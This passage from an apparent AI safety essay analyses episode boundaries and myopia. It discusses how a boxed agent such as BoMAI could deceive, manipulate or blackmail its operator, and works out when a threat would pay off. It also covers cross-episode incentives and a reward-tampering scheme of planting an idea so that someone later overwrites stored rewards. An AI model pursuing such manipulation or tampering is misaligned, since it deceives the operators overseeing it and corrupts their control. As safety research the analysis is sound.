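If the second operator ended the episode, the agent would lose all its remaining reward, so visible manipulation would become a bad plan. The safeguard works less well in Dai's example, because someone who has just acquired a worldview that feels deeply insightful may look like someone having a good day at work. The second operator also cannot undo manipulation that has already happened, and ending the episode opens the door and lets out the person whose state of mind caused the alarm.

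Dai also saw a difficulty with using a rival AI as the guard instead. In a debate between two systems, the one about to lose could claim that its opponent was hacking the judge's mind and that the judge should stop reading. Cohen suggested that the judge should then stop and give the accuser a 25 percent chance of victory. Dai pointed out that this would reward real attacks, since an attacker would win 75 percent of the time even after its opponent had exposed it. Cohen then relied on an assumption he attributed to the debate proposal, that confusing a judge is harder than exposing someone else's attempt to do so. Dai thought this assumed away a large class of human weaknesses, including any that resemble software bugs that let an attacker's input take over a computer.

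Cohen put more weight on the chance to try again. A hypnotized operator would not be a catastrophe, so the designers could change the setup and run it again. Cohen and colleagues treat deception the same way. If a convincing solution turns out to be faulty, a team that now understands the problem better can evaluate the next proposal. In the following episode, the team can ask the agent for the best argument against it. They write that designers can tinker with a failure like this, but not with one that could end humanity.

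Dai replied that tinkering itself adds risk. Suppose some of the ways the agent could hack a mind are catastrophic. A team that abandons the design after the first hacked operator is exposed to one method, while a team that blocks each method it sees and tries again is exposed to a new one each time until it gets a useful answer. If one of 1,000 equally likely methods is catastrophic, the chance of having hit it after $r$ different methods is $r/1{,}000$, so 50 rounds raise the risk from 0.1 percent to 5 percent.

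Cohen was not persuaded, mainly because he thought catastrophic methods would be very rare without optimization pressure toward them. If the true proportion were one in a million, 50 rounds would bring the risk to only 0.005 percent. Dai's logic about repetition is sound, but how much it matters depends on a proportion that nobody knows. Redesign also has a drawback whatever that proportion is, because designers block what they notice, and after many rounds the methods that remain are disproportionately ones that leave an operator looking and feeling normal.

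### Blackmail

Cohen and colleagues regard blackmail as more serious than deception. The agent could threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gave it high rewards. Because the agent does not care about the outside world, it would have no incentive to disable the threat after receiving them.

They do not think this is extremely dangerous, because the agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, who would have to act on its behalf, knowingly or unknowingly. A credible threat is hard to construct, since the operator could avoid the threatened outcome by doing nothing outside the room. They also doubt that threatening an existential catastrophe would be the agent's most credible option.

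The first reason works well against a threat that needs the operator's cooperation, but less well against harm that the operator might do unknowingly. Operators have to go home, and they cannot easily avoid acting on an idea if they do not know which idea it is. An agent could claim to have already planted such an idea and offer the antidote in exchange for full marks. But because the agent is indifferent, it gains nothing from planting a harmful idea or supplying a real antidote. The operator therefore has little reason to believe that either exists, and giving the agent full marks would provide no protection.

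A firm policy of leaving would also make threats risky for the agent. Suppose an episode has 30 timesteps, honest work earns 0.7 per step, and the agent makes its threat after step 10. Continuing to work honestly would earn another 14. A successful threat would earn 20, and a failed one would earn nothing, because the operator would press the button and the software would fill in zeros for the remaining steps. The threat is therefore worth making only if its chance of success is above 70 percent. Operators who have practiced walking out should keep the chance below that, though they would still lose the episode's work whenever the agent misjudged the odds and made a threat that failed.

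### How far a conversation changes beliefs

Dai and Cohen made their argument in 2019, when there was little evidence about how persuasive an AI could be. The best recent test is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for a median of 14 minutes with an AI or a human trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic.

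Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people's views 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI systems beat the debaters by another 4.6 points. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent across the groups of human persuaders. In a later experiment, where participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, an AI increased donations more than three times as much as professional canvassers did.

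The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. This supports Dai's suggestion of limiting the agent's answers, though the slowed AI still moved people by nearly 10 points. Accuracy mattered less than the number of claims. When more of the claims were wrong, participants were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up, so an operator's sense of being misled would be a poor way to detect false claims.

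Covert persuasion had much less effect than open persuasion in a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They assigned 3,160 people to use a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up, an ordinary chatbot, or the ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. The researchers conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots cannot force people into persuasive conversations. But BoMAI's operator is in a locked room with one screen and must read and score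 everything on it, so the effect of the open conversation is probably the better guide to how much BoMAI could change the operator's views.

An AI can also change people's minds without being told to. In experiments reported in *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI that only supplied facts and counterarguments reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 11.6 points, about as much as one instructed to persuade. The effect depended on evidence and argument, which a research assistant routinely provides.

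The evidence conflicts on whether it would help operators to know the agent's goal. In *Just the Facts*, telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), participants saw a card before the chat that disclosed the intent to persuade and printed the chatbot's actual instructions, and persuasion fell on all 60 policy issues. The results may differ because of the topics or because of how specific the warnings were. If specificity explains the difference, operators should learn exactly how the agent earns its reward instead of hearing a general caution.

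### How long the change lasts and how far it travels

Most of the persuasive effect fades. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026 and got new ratings from 2,782 of them, a median of ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. According to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), after only one month about half of the effect remained in British experiments and about a third in American ones. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with an AI reduced people's confidence in their political beliefs for up to 21 days but never increased it. If that result carries over, it would be easier for the agent to weaken an operator's confidence in a belief than to strengthen it.

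Persuasion that fades over time can still affect what an operator does on the first evening. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a conversation with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. The conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, so measuring an operator's opinions as they leave the room would be a weak test of what they will do next.

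For Dai's disaster to happen, the idea has to keep spreading after the operator passes it on. If each convert wins over $R$ others on average and $R$ is below 1, the expected number of believers, counting the operator, is $1/(1-R)$, which is 2 when $R$ is 0.5 and 10 when $R$ is 0.9. If $R$ is above 1, only a shortage of new listeners would stop the growth. Hackenburg and colleagues measured what participants themselves came to believe and give, so their results don't directly measure $R$.

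Persuasion is harder outside the room than in it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the strong persuasive effects found in experiments have not appeared in real life, even though every political campaign and intelligence agency can use the same technology. Whatever protects the public from chatbots would also protect it from an operator's new philosophy. The operator is also a weaker persuader than a chatbot, since the ordinary people whom Hackenburg and colleagues recruited to argue a case moved their partners by only 4.7 points.

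These results come from brief conversations, each about a single policy, with systems far less capable than the one BoMAI's designers had in mind. They suggest that a runaway idea is unlikely if the operator only repeats the agent's arguments from memory in conversation. But an operator who wrote the arguments down and asked an ordinary chatbot to argue for them would recover most of the speed and volume lost in human retelling.

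## Effects that outlast an episode and reach later ones

An idea that an operator carries out of the sealed room may spread for years without changing any reward the agent receives. Training changes an agent in response to recorded rewards, so an idea that never comes back to the room cannot influence training. But if the operator returns the next morning still convinced that the agent deserves full marks, they will judge the next episode more generously.

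The dishwashing robot's flood had effects of both kinds. The stain on the neighbor's ceiling did not change the owner's scores, but the damaged floor meant the robot washed fewer plates the next day. Suppose closing the tap would have meant washing one fewer plate, worth 1 point, and the damaged floor lowered the next day's score by 3 points. A training procedure that compared two-day totals would favor closing the tap by 2 points. If the water had damaged only the neighbor's ceiling, the same procedure would favor leaving the tap open by 1 point, however expensive the ceiling was.

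To classify an effect such as the flood, hold everything else equal and compare the expected return of each later episode $k$ with and without it:

$$\mathbb{E}[G_k \mid \text{flood}] - \mathbb{E}[G_k \mid \text{no flood}]$$

The agent can gain future reward by causing or preventing the flood only if the flood changes the reward in some later episode. In that case, the agent could trade reward now against reward then. A cross-episode incentive is pressure from training to make such trades, and it can arise only from effects that change later rewards.

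Training does not necessarily favor a trade just because one is possible. BoMAI's operators also carry effects from one episode into the next, but its algorithm plans only for the current episode's return, so it does not take the trade into account. A cross-episode incentive can be helpful, and here it would make the robot turn off the tap. But the same incentive would also favor hiding a good sponge for tomorrow or, in a more capable robot, gaining control of the owner's scoring app today to use it next week. Power gained in one episode would then be useful in the next, and the safety argument's premise that the agent is myopic would fail.

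### Robots that start where they left off

In a physical workspace, objects stay where the robot left them until a person or a learned routine puts them back. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot learning to close a door. Normally, someone opens the door again after each attempt. Without that person, the robot has to open the door itself before it can practice closing it, and a robot rewarded only for a closed door has no incentive to do so.

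Ordinary training resets the scene every 100 to 1,000 steps, or every few seconds or minutes of operation. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a person could reasonably help every few hours or days, or every 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps. They tested in simulation how well several methods work with resets this rare. In the three tasks below, the learners with rare resets got a fresh scene every 100,000 or 200,000 steps, and the learner with frequent resets got one every 200 or 300. The maximum score is 1.

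| Method | Moving a mug | Closing a door | Inserting a peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner, rare resets | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Alternates between doing and undoing the task, rare resets | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Alternates between the task and seeking unfamiliar states, rare resets | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Practices a planned series of easier goals, rare resets | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Ordinary learner, frequent resets | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

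Learning to undo the task was enough for the door but not for the peg. Sharma and colleagues suggest that resets keep a learner close to the starting and goal states, while a learner without them drifts into situations from which it rarely succeeds. However, drifting helped the mug-moving policies handle random starting positions. In tests from such positions, the policy trained with frequent resets lost 37.4 percent of its performance, while two trained with rare resets lost 2 and 14.3 percent.

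Another of their experiments separates the end of an episode in the data from the end of an episode in the world. A simulated cheetah learned to run and a simulated fish learned to swim to a target, and both learned much less well when resets became rare. Sharma and colleagues then added an artificial end every 1,000 steps. The learner estimates the value $Q$ of an action from the reward $r$ plus the discounted value of what follows, but at every thousandth step they dropped the second part:

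$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow \begin{cases} r(s_t,a_t) & \text{if } t \text{ is a multiple of } 1{,}000 \\ r(s_t,a_t) + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Rewards after that step no longer counted, but the animal carried on from wherever it was. This effectively solved the problem for the cheetah, which runs on an endless plane and can practice its gait anywhere. It did not help the fish, which has to leave the target before it can practice reaching it again, because ending the sum of rewards does not move the fish.

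### Robot learning in 2026

Robotics has since turned to vision-language-action models, large pretrained networks that convert camera images and a written instruction into movements. Rare resets are a problem for these models too. In *CRONOS*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained two of them on simulated pick-and-place tasks of 80 steps each, starting each task in the scene left by the previous one unless the scene had been reset. OpenVLA's success rate was 65 percent with a reset before every task, 37 percent with one every 4 tasks, and zero with one every 32. SpatialVLA's fell from 65 percent to 25 and then 2.

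Objects gradually scattered beyond the robot's reach, where no attempt could earn a reward. Returning the arm to its usual starting position before each task helped somewhat. A scripted check that restored the scene whenever an object had fallen or moved out of reach helped more. With the longest interval between regular resets, this check raised SpatialVLA's success rate from 14 to 64 percent. Training the model to tidy up did not help, because tidying was as hard to learn as the original tasks.

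Wu and colleagues write down a training objective that adds up discounted rewards across successive tasks. Taken literally, it rewards a robot for leaving the table in good order for the next task. Roboticists might welcome this, since it would save someone from tidying. But a designer who relies on myopia has to avoid this objective, because it also rewards anything else the robot can do now to raise its score later.

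Experiments on physical robots show how much a reset has to restore. In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) built an arm with two learned routines, one that puts a cube in a tray and one that takes it out, so that each prepares the scene for the other. The first routine worked when they ran it alone but failed all five times when the two alternated. Each episode began with the arm wherever the last one had ended, while every human demonstration had begun from a fixed home position. Sending the arm home between episodes, which takes about five seconds, solved this. A person still has to help when the cube ends up out of reach. For longer comparisons, they planned to vary the order of sessions to guard against drift from motor heating, lighting and wear, which putting the cube back does not reset.

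Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) mostly do without resets in *Find Something You Can't Do*. After each episode, their system identifies which tasks the scene now allows and favors those at which the robot has recently done badly. They argue that a robot able to restore any scene might already have much of the skill it is trying to learn. In one six-hour run, the robot completed 456 episodes and people had to fix the scene 30 times, about once every 12 minutes. Across eight tasks, the success rate rose from 55 to 71.9 percent.

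The system decides the reward by comparing photographs taken before and after the episode, which helps it avoid crediting the robot for an object already in place from an earlier episode. However, the scene left by earlier episodes still determines which tasks are possible and how hard they are.

Other researchers are automating the reset. In *ENPIRE* (2026), AI coding agents write the reset routines, including one that pulls a graphics card out of a computer's motherboard and carries it back to a waiting position. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends that evaluations record human resets and interventions, because two robots that made the same number of attempts may have needed very different amounts of help.

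Some effects cannot be undone by any routine. In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) had a simulated arm move objects around a table and shifted the targets closer and closer to the edge. Without resets, the share of test runs that ended in a state the robot could not recover from rose from 0.10 to 0.95. With resets, it stayed at zero. They then added a shelf just below the edge, within the robot's reach. Objects left the table as often as before, but no run ended with the robot stuck, so the earlier rise came from irreversibility, not task difficulty.

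If each episode has a probability $q$ of an irreversible mistake, the probability that a robot without resets can still work after $n$ episodes is $(1-q)^n$. With $q$ at 1 percent, this is about 37 percent after 100 episodes and 0.7 percent after 500. Myopia does not make a robot careful, so designers might penalize lasting changes directly. This approach belongs with boundaries defined over states of the world.

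### The episode designers name and the episode training rewards

Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode" in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behavior in training to gain power. The intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit that designers choose to call an episode, usually with a reward at the end, such as a game of chess or a chatbot's conversation with one user. The incentivized episode is the period after an action that training actively punishes a model for not optimizing over. Training puts no direct pressure on the model to care about anything after that period.

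The incentivized episode cannot be longer than the training run. If training runs from January 1 to July 1, no update can reflect consequences more than six months after an action. The incentivized episode may be far shorter, but designers cannot shorten it just by calling a shorter period an episode. Carlsmith's definition covers only direct pressure from training. A model might still acquire long-term goals from short episodes, but that is a question about what the agent has learned.

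In language models, the episode a developer has in mind can differ from the incentivized episode. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), so a developer might call each prediction an episode. But in the standard transformer architecture, the network reuses its internal results from earlier tokens when it predicts later ones. Training therefore favors computation at one token that helps predict later ones, so the incentivized episode is longer than one prediction.

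Designers often have good reason to treat the intuitive and incentivized episodes as the same. The environment may reset between episodes, or actions in one may have no obvious way to affect another. The robot in the damp kitchen meets neither condition, so whether its intuitive and incentivized episodes are the same depends on how its training procedure assigns credit.

### One reward today or ten tomorrow

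Carlsmith describes a simple test in which, each day, an agent can either take 1 reward for itself or give 10 to the next day's agent. The designers call each day an episode. Taking the reward is called defecting and giving is called cooperating, as in the prisoner's dilemma from game theory.

If yesterday's agent cooperated, today's agent gets 11 for defecting and 10 for cooperating. If yesterday's agent defected, today's agent gets 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. Defecting earns 1 more in both cases, so an agent that maximizes today's reward always defects. But after the first day, an agent that defects every day earns 1 per day, while one that cooperates every day earns 10. If training consistently produces cooperation, the incentivized episode is longer than a day.

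The test comes from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), which used smaller stakes. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the reward at the next step by 1. The agents were supposedly myopic, with a discount factor of zero, and could not observe their own previous action. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if some behavior would raise performance. They call it revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and experience, would come to adopt that behavior more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. The incentive to cooperate is always present in this test, and the designers want it to stay hidden.

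It stayed hidden in almost every run with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm. Such an algorithm makes an action more or less likely according to the reward that followed it. Suppose the agent defects with probability $p$, controlled by a single adjustable number passed through a sigmoid function, and let $y$ be whatever it inherited from yesterday, either 0 or 10. In Carlsmith's version, the average update to that number is proportional to

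$$p(1-p)\big[(y+1) - y\big] = p(1-p)$$

The inheritance cancels out because the agent receives it whichever action it takes today. The result is positive for every $p$ between 0 and 1, so on average each update pushes the agent toward defection, even though cooperating would make it ten times richer in the long run.

Q-learning can behave differently. In the version that Krueger and colleagues tested, the agent keeps a running average of the reward that followed each action. It picks at random 10 percent of the time and otherwise picks the action with the higher average. The averages mix good days with bad ones. Suppose an agent playing Carlsmith's game spends 100 days mostly cooperating and another 100 mostly defecting, and picks the less favored action on 5 percent of days. Excluding the days when it switches, its average rewards are as follows.

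| | Average reward for cooperating | Average reward for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly cooperative period | 9.5 (95 days) | 10.5 (5 days) |
| Mostly defecting period | 0.5 (5 days) | 1.5 (95 days) |
| Both periods together | 9.05 | 1.95 |

Defecting yields 1 more reward in each period, but cooperating has a far higher average reward when the periods are combined, because most of the cooperation happened when the agent was inheriting gifts. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. A Q-learning agent that cannot see what it did yesterday cannot tell the two periods apart.

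Krueger and colleagues found that Q-learning agents kept cooperating almost 90 percent of the time in only 10 of 30 runs, and only with a special start. Each agent began as if it had just cooperated, with an invented memory of being punished for defecting twice in a row. Without this start, the agents always learned to defect. Where cooperation did take hold, it persisted in much longer runs of 50,000 steps. The result shows that a discount factor of zero does not guarantee myopic behavior, but it does not suggest that Q-learning usually produces cooperation.

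### Selecting among whole agents

Agents cooperated more readily when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of agents from the best 20 percent. Each agent still learned by a myopic policy-gradient method, and selection used only the reward from the last step before each comparison. With large populations and frequent comparisons, the agents often cooperated.

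In Carlsmith's example, an agent that has cooperated all week scores 10 on the day of the comparison, and one that has defected all week scores 1. Selection is based on a single day's score, but that score depends on what the agent did the day before. A cooperator that switches to defecting scores 11 once, then falls to 1 and becomes a candidate for replacement.

Krueger and colleagues call the selection step an outer loop because it runs around the ordinary learning process. Outer loops other than population-based training can also cause problems. When the researchers used a policy-gradient method as the outer loop to maximize total reward over several steps, the agents also learned to cooperate.

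An outer loop can be as informal as a product trial. If a company tests five kitchen robots for a month and keeps the one with the best final week, it has created an outer loop that favors robots that spend the first three weeks preparing for the fourth. Carlsmith makes a similar point with 1,000 agents that each play 100 games of StarCraft, where only the score in the last game determines which one survives. He adds that such selection may be much weaker than the pressure from gradient descent. Choosing one agent out of 1,000 provides at most about 10 bits of information, while gradient descent can adjust every parameter after every game.

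As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, in which several learners rotate through separate copies of the environment. The benefit of an agent's cooperation then goes to a different agent, so cooperating no longer improves its own score relative to the others. Swapping ended majority cooperation in the Q-learning experiments. Under population-based training, it brought cooperation close to the baseline, except in small populations with very frequent comparisons, where agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

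Swapping works only if the copies do not influence one another. Isolation can fail in software too. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found for the evaluation organization METR that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had shared a message board. The learners must also be separate. If a company installs the same policy in every robot and selects among policies by the fleet's total score, a robot that prepares a kitchen for its successor still helps the policy they both run.

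Swapping also failed in a more realistic simulation, where a system recommended news articles and its choices gradually changed which users stayed and what interested them. Population-based training made the system accurate sooner but also changed the users more. Krueger and colleagues think swapping is unsuitable here because the copies diverge, so the best behavior in one may be wrong in another. This is discouraging for household robots, because kitchens differ too.

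### Agents that reason about their other episodes

Later work describes how even an agent that truly maximizes current reward might cooperate with its future self. *Open Problems with Myopia*, a forum post, describes a button that gives an agent 1 reward in this episode and takes away 10 in the next. A myopic agent should press it. But the agent may expect earlier versions of itself to have reasoned as it does now. In that case, if it presses, it concludes that its predecessor probably pressed too, leaving it with 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, it expects 0. Refraining therefore looks better, although the agent's choice can't change what its predecessor did.

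Uncertainty about the date can have a similar effect on an agent that cares only about the current episode, because it does not know which episode that is. Suppose the button gives 1 reward now but takes 10 from every episode after the thousandth. An agent that assigns probability $p$ to already being past the thousandth episode expects $1 - 10p$ from pressing, so it refrains once $p$ is above 10 percent.

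A commenter on the post expects policy-gradient training to remove such cooperation from reward-seeking agents if they meet enough similar situations, but thinks selection among whole policies could encourage it. In February 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, published an essay arguing that reward-seeking systems may respond to distant incentives even though training used only local ones. For example, a rival country could promise to reward an AI later for helping it now. The essay describes this as worryingly likely. These are arguments, not experimental results, but they suggest that a well-chosen training algorithm may not be enough to keep an agent focused on one episode.

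### How to tell whether an algorithm is episodic

Wei Dai once asked the alignment researcher Paul Christiano for a procedure that a person or computer could follow to determine whether a learning algorithm is episodic. Another participant in their online discussion had described an algorithm that seemed to depend only on performance in the current episode. Dai had to simulate it mentally to see that it was not episodic, and wanted a quicker way to check.

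A training procedure that uses only the current day's reward can still settle on a policy that benefits later days. Suppose that a procedure for Carlsmith's game keeps the current policy if today's reward is at least 5 and otherwise replaces it with "always cooperate" or "always defect", chosen at random. A defector lasts at most two days, because its inheritance runs out. Sooner or later the procedure picks two cooperators in a row, and the second inherits 10 every day and stays forever.

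Christiano did not think a mechanical test existed for this or for almost any other property discussed in such arguments. He suggested asking whether an algorithm is more likely to produce policies whose actions lead to high rewards in future episodes. The algorithm under discussion clearly was, because any policy that survived for long had to have this property. He saw no obvious mechanism for this in normal reinforcement learning, but agreed that the question stays open until someone proves that an algorithm converges to maximizing reward within each episode. When Dai asked whether such proofs existed, Christiano answered that most algorithms in use are known to converge to this at least roughly.

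The Q-learning experiments show a limit to that reassurance. Krueger and colleagues note that the averages their agents use are guaranteed to converge if the agent observes the full state of its environment and keeps a separate estimate for each state. Their agents could not see what they had done the day before, so the guarantee did not apply. A physical robot also cannot see the damp under the floorboards or remember every earlier episode, so a proof that assumes it can may be of little use in predicting what training will produce.

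Carlsmith recommends examining the training process in detail and running experiments. In a kitchen, engineers could let a robot lay out a clean sponge for the next day each evening instead of washing one more plate. They could train one group of robots in kitchens where the sponge stays and another in kitchens where someone removes it overnight. If the first group learned to lay out the sponge more often, training would be rewarding preparation for later episodes. A negative result would be weaker evidence, since the robots might have needed more training to discover the trade.

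Alex Ray, who worked on Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments for training agents to avoid unsafe states, predicted that episode boundaries will probably become obsolete. He described them as weak and permeable, and his main reason was that humans learn and are generally intelligent without them. He held this view only weakly. Another participant in the discussion replied that the question of which behavior the training process rewards would remain even without episode boundaries.

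Robot experiments from 2026 support part of Ray's prediction. Fang and colleagues let the scene carry over from one episode to the next, and people step in only for rescues. But their software still divides the work into attempts and gives each one its own reward, and Telrandhe and Sharma end every attempt within about 48 seconds. Since the state of the tabletop no longer shows where one episode ends and the next begins, the boundary has to be marked in the robot's data.

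## Boundaries defined over observations

The simplest way to mark the boundary in data is to say that the episode ends when an end signal appears there. The signal can be a step count, a flag or a particular observation. Designers choose a function $E$ that takes the history $h_{\le t}$ of everything recorded up to step $t$ and returns 0 or 1. The episode ends at the first step for which

$$E(h_{\le t}) = 1$$

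For the dishwashing robot, $E$ could return 1 when the step count reaches 600, or when a camera image shows an empty sink.

This definition is appealing because a computer can apply it without any theory of what the world contains. A programmer who counts steps does not have to decide what a tap is, and an auditor who later runs $E$ on the same log will get the same answer. The definition also settles which episode is which. A reader of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* asked whether BoMAI, after a low reward early in episode 117, might arrange for that episode to happen many more times with better results. Cohen answered that in all of the agent's world-models, episode 117 is just a string of actions on an input tape and a string of observations and rewards on an output tape. The agent considers no course of action in which that episode happens twice.

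However, $E$ determines only when recording stops. Whether the agent stops caring at that point depends on how engineers train it.

### Termination and truncation

Sharma and colleagues created artificial ends for their simulated cheetah by dropping the discounted value of what follows from the learning target, the number toward which the algorithm moves its estimate of a state's value. At any end signal, engineers can either drop that part or keep it. If $s'$ is the next state, $v(s')$ its estimated value and $\gamma$ the discount factor, the target $y$ is

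$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{at a termination} \\ r + \gamma\, v(s') & \text{at a truncation} \end{cases}$$

The terms "termination" and "truncation" come from *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard software interface for training environments. An episode terminates when the environment reaches a state after which no further reward is available, such as checkmate in chess. Experimenters truncate an episode when they stop it at a time limit, even though the agent could have kept collecting rewards.

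With $r = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and a next state worth 50, the target is 1 at a termination and 50.5 at a truncation. At this discount factor, a value of 50 corresponds to about 69 more steps with a reward of 1 each. At a truncation, 98 percent of the target therefore comes from rewards that the agent expects after the end signal. *Gymnasium* illustrates the difference with a car that races for a fixed number of laps. If the last lap ends in a termination, the agent should optimize for exactly that number of laps, whereas with a truncation it learns to drive as if the race would continue.

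An auditor who sees only that an episode stopped at step 1,000 cannot tell which target the engineers used. Common advice favors the target that undermines myopia. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) argue that engineers should keep the second part of the target when a task has no natural end, because the time limit is then only a training convenience. They trained a simulated one-legged robot this way on 200-step episodes, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports significant improvements from the same treatment, especially for a simulated ant and cheetah, which often reached the time limit. It adds that researchers often overlook this choice or don't document it.

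A robot trained according to this advice plans past every end signal it has received. In a simulator this does little harm, because the reset discards the continuation that the robot was planning for. Pardo and colleagues point out that their agent never experiences a transition from the last state of one episode to the first state of the next. But a robot in a kitchen that starts each day as the robot left it does experience that transition, so it has a reason to prepare the kitchen for the next day and, if it is capable enough, to influence the owner for the same purpose.

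A designer who relies on myopia therefore needs terminations, like the one built into BoMAI's return.

### What an agent does when it can see the end coming

Even with a termination, the agent has to know how much time is left. Pardo and colleagues show this with a small grid in which one goal pays 50 and another pays 20. Each move costs 1, staying put is free, and an episode lasts at most three steps. A cell next to the larger goal is worth 49. An agent that cannot see the clock learns the value of a cell two moves away by mixing two kinds of experience. In about two-thirds of cases another step follows, and in the rest the episode ends:

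$$v = \tfrac{2}{3}\,(-1 + 0.99 \times 49) + \tfrac{1}{3}\,(-1) \approx 31.3$$

With one step left, this agent cannot reach the goal and would do best to stay put for a reward of 0. But it values the cell at 31.3 regardless of how much time is left, so it heads for the goal anyway. Its decision counts rewards that would come only after the episode ends, even though every episode ended in a termination. Methods such as REINFORCE, which learn from complete returns instead of estimates of the next state's value, do not have this particular problem.

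Giving the agent a clock solves the problem but encourages actions at the end of an episode that would turn out badly if the episode continued. Suppose an agent can wait in a safe state for no reward or jump into a trap. The jump gives a reward of 1, and every step in the trap gives a reward of −1. If the episode has $T$ steps, an agent with a clock learns to wait for $T-1$ steps and then jump. The hopping robot did something similar when Pardo and colleagues gave it a clock and a limit of 300 steps. It threw itself forward just before the end to gain distance, which they call a "photo finish", and would have fallen over if the simulation had continued.

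A physical robot's world always continues after an episode ends, so the fall would happen just after the last reward. The safety argument requires this myopia, which concentrates damage just after the boundary.

### The reward entered and the reward stored

The argument for the sealed room also depends on an episode's rewards being final before the door opens. If the agent's data show a reward of 0.7 for some step, at least two physical facts fit this number: the operator entered 0.7, and a memory cell in the computer holds 0.7. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that considers whether it could trick the operator into leaving the room and then starting a process that leads to someone tampering with that cell.

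BoMAI's set of world-models contains hypotheses of both kinds. Under one, which can be written $\nu_E$, the reward is what the operator enters. Under the other, $\nu_S$, the reward is what the computer later reads from memory. The agent compares them using Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{w(\nu_S \mid h)}{w(\nu_E \mid h)} = \frac{w(\nu_S)}{w(\nu_E)} \times \frac{P(h \mid \nu_S)}{P(h \mid \nu_E)}$$

As long as nobody has altered the memory, the recorded history is equally probable under both hypotheses, so the last factor is 1 and the agent's initial odds don't change. If it starts out thinking $\nu_E$ three times as likely as $\nu_S$, it will still think so after a million episodes. BoMAI plans with only the most probable world-model, so even a slight initial preference for $\nu_S$ would determine what it does.

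The agent would choose different plans under the two hypotheses. Suppose an episode has 30 steps and honest work earns 0.7 per step, or 21 in total. The agent could instead use the conversation to plant an idea that will lead someone to overwrite all 30 stored rewards with the maximum. The operator finds this conversation less useful and gives it 15 in total, and the scheme works half the time.

| Plan | Value if the entered reward counts | Value if the stored reward counts |
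|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 21 | 21 |
| Planting the idea | 15 | 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 15 = 22.5 |

An agent that plans with $\nu_S$ chooses to plant the idea. It has a reason to influence events after the door opens, even though the walls held and the end signal arrived on time. The end signal marks when the computer records the last reward, but under $\nu_S$ the reward that counts is the one someone reads later. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a diagram with "nice" properties does not guarantee that the agent behaves nicely.

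Tampering would make the two hypotheses' predictions differ, but the evidence would favor the wrong hypothesis, because the agent learns from its record, and after a successful alteration the record contains a 1 where $\nu_E$ predicted 0.7. Designers could keep a second copy of the rewards on a disk in a safe and train the agent from that copy. Doing so would refute the hypothesis about the original memory cell, but the agent could form the same hypothesis about the disk.

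### Whether an untested difference matters

In the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Paul Christiano questioned whether this problem needed special treatment. If a world-model differs from the intended one in its predictions about actions the agent actually takes, it should lose probability once the results are observed. Cohen replied that the hypothesis about stored rewards differs only in its predictions about actions the agent does not take, which are never tested.

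Christiano answered that in that case the difference would do no harm. An agent acts on an incentive to corrupt the memory only if it expects to benefit, and the two models then make different predictions about an action it actually takes. If the intended model is right, the other model loses probability each time this happens. The agent could therefore act on the incentive only finitely many times.

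Cohen accepted the logic but wanted a result that did not depend on dangerous behavior along the way. His standard seems right for a system of this kind, because "finitely many" attempts could include one that succeeds. Christiano doubted that Cohen's construction met this standard either, since many things other than computer memory could cause similar problems. Cohen's remedy is a prior (a set of initial probabilities) that disfavors hypotheses such as $\nu_S$. This remedy is part of the question of whether the agent's learned model contains the boundary.

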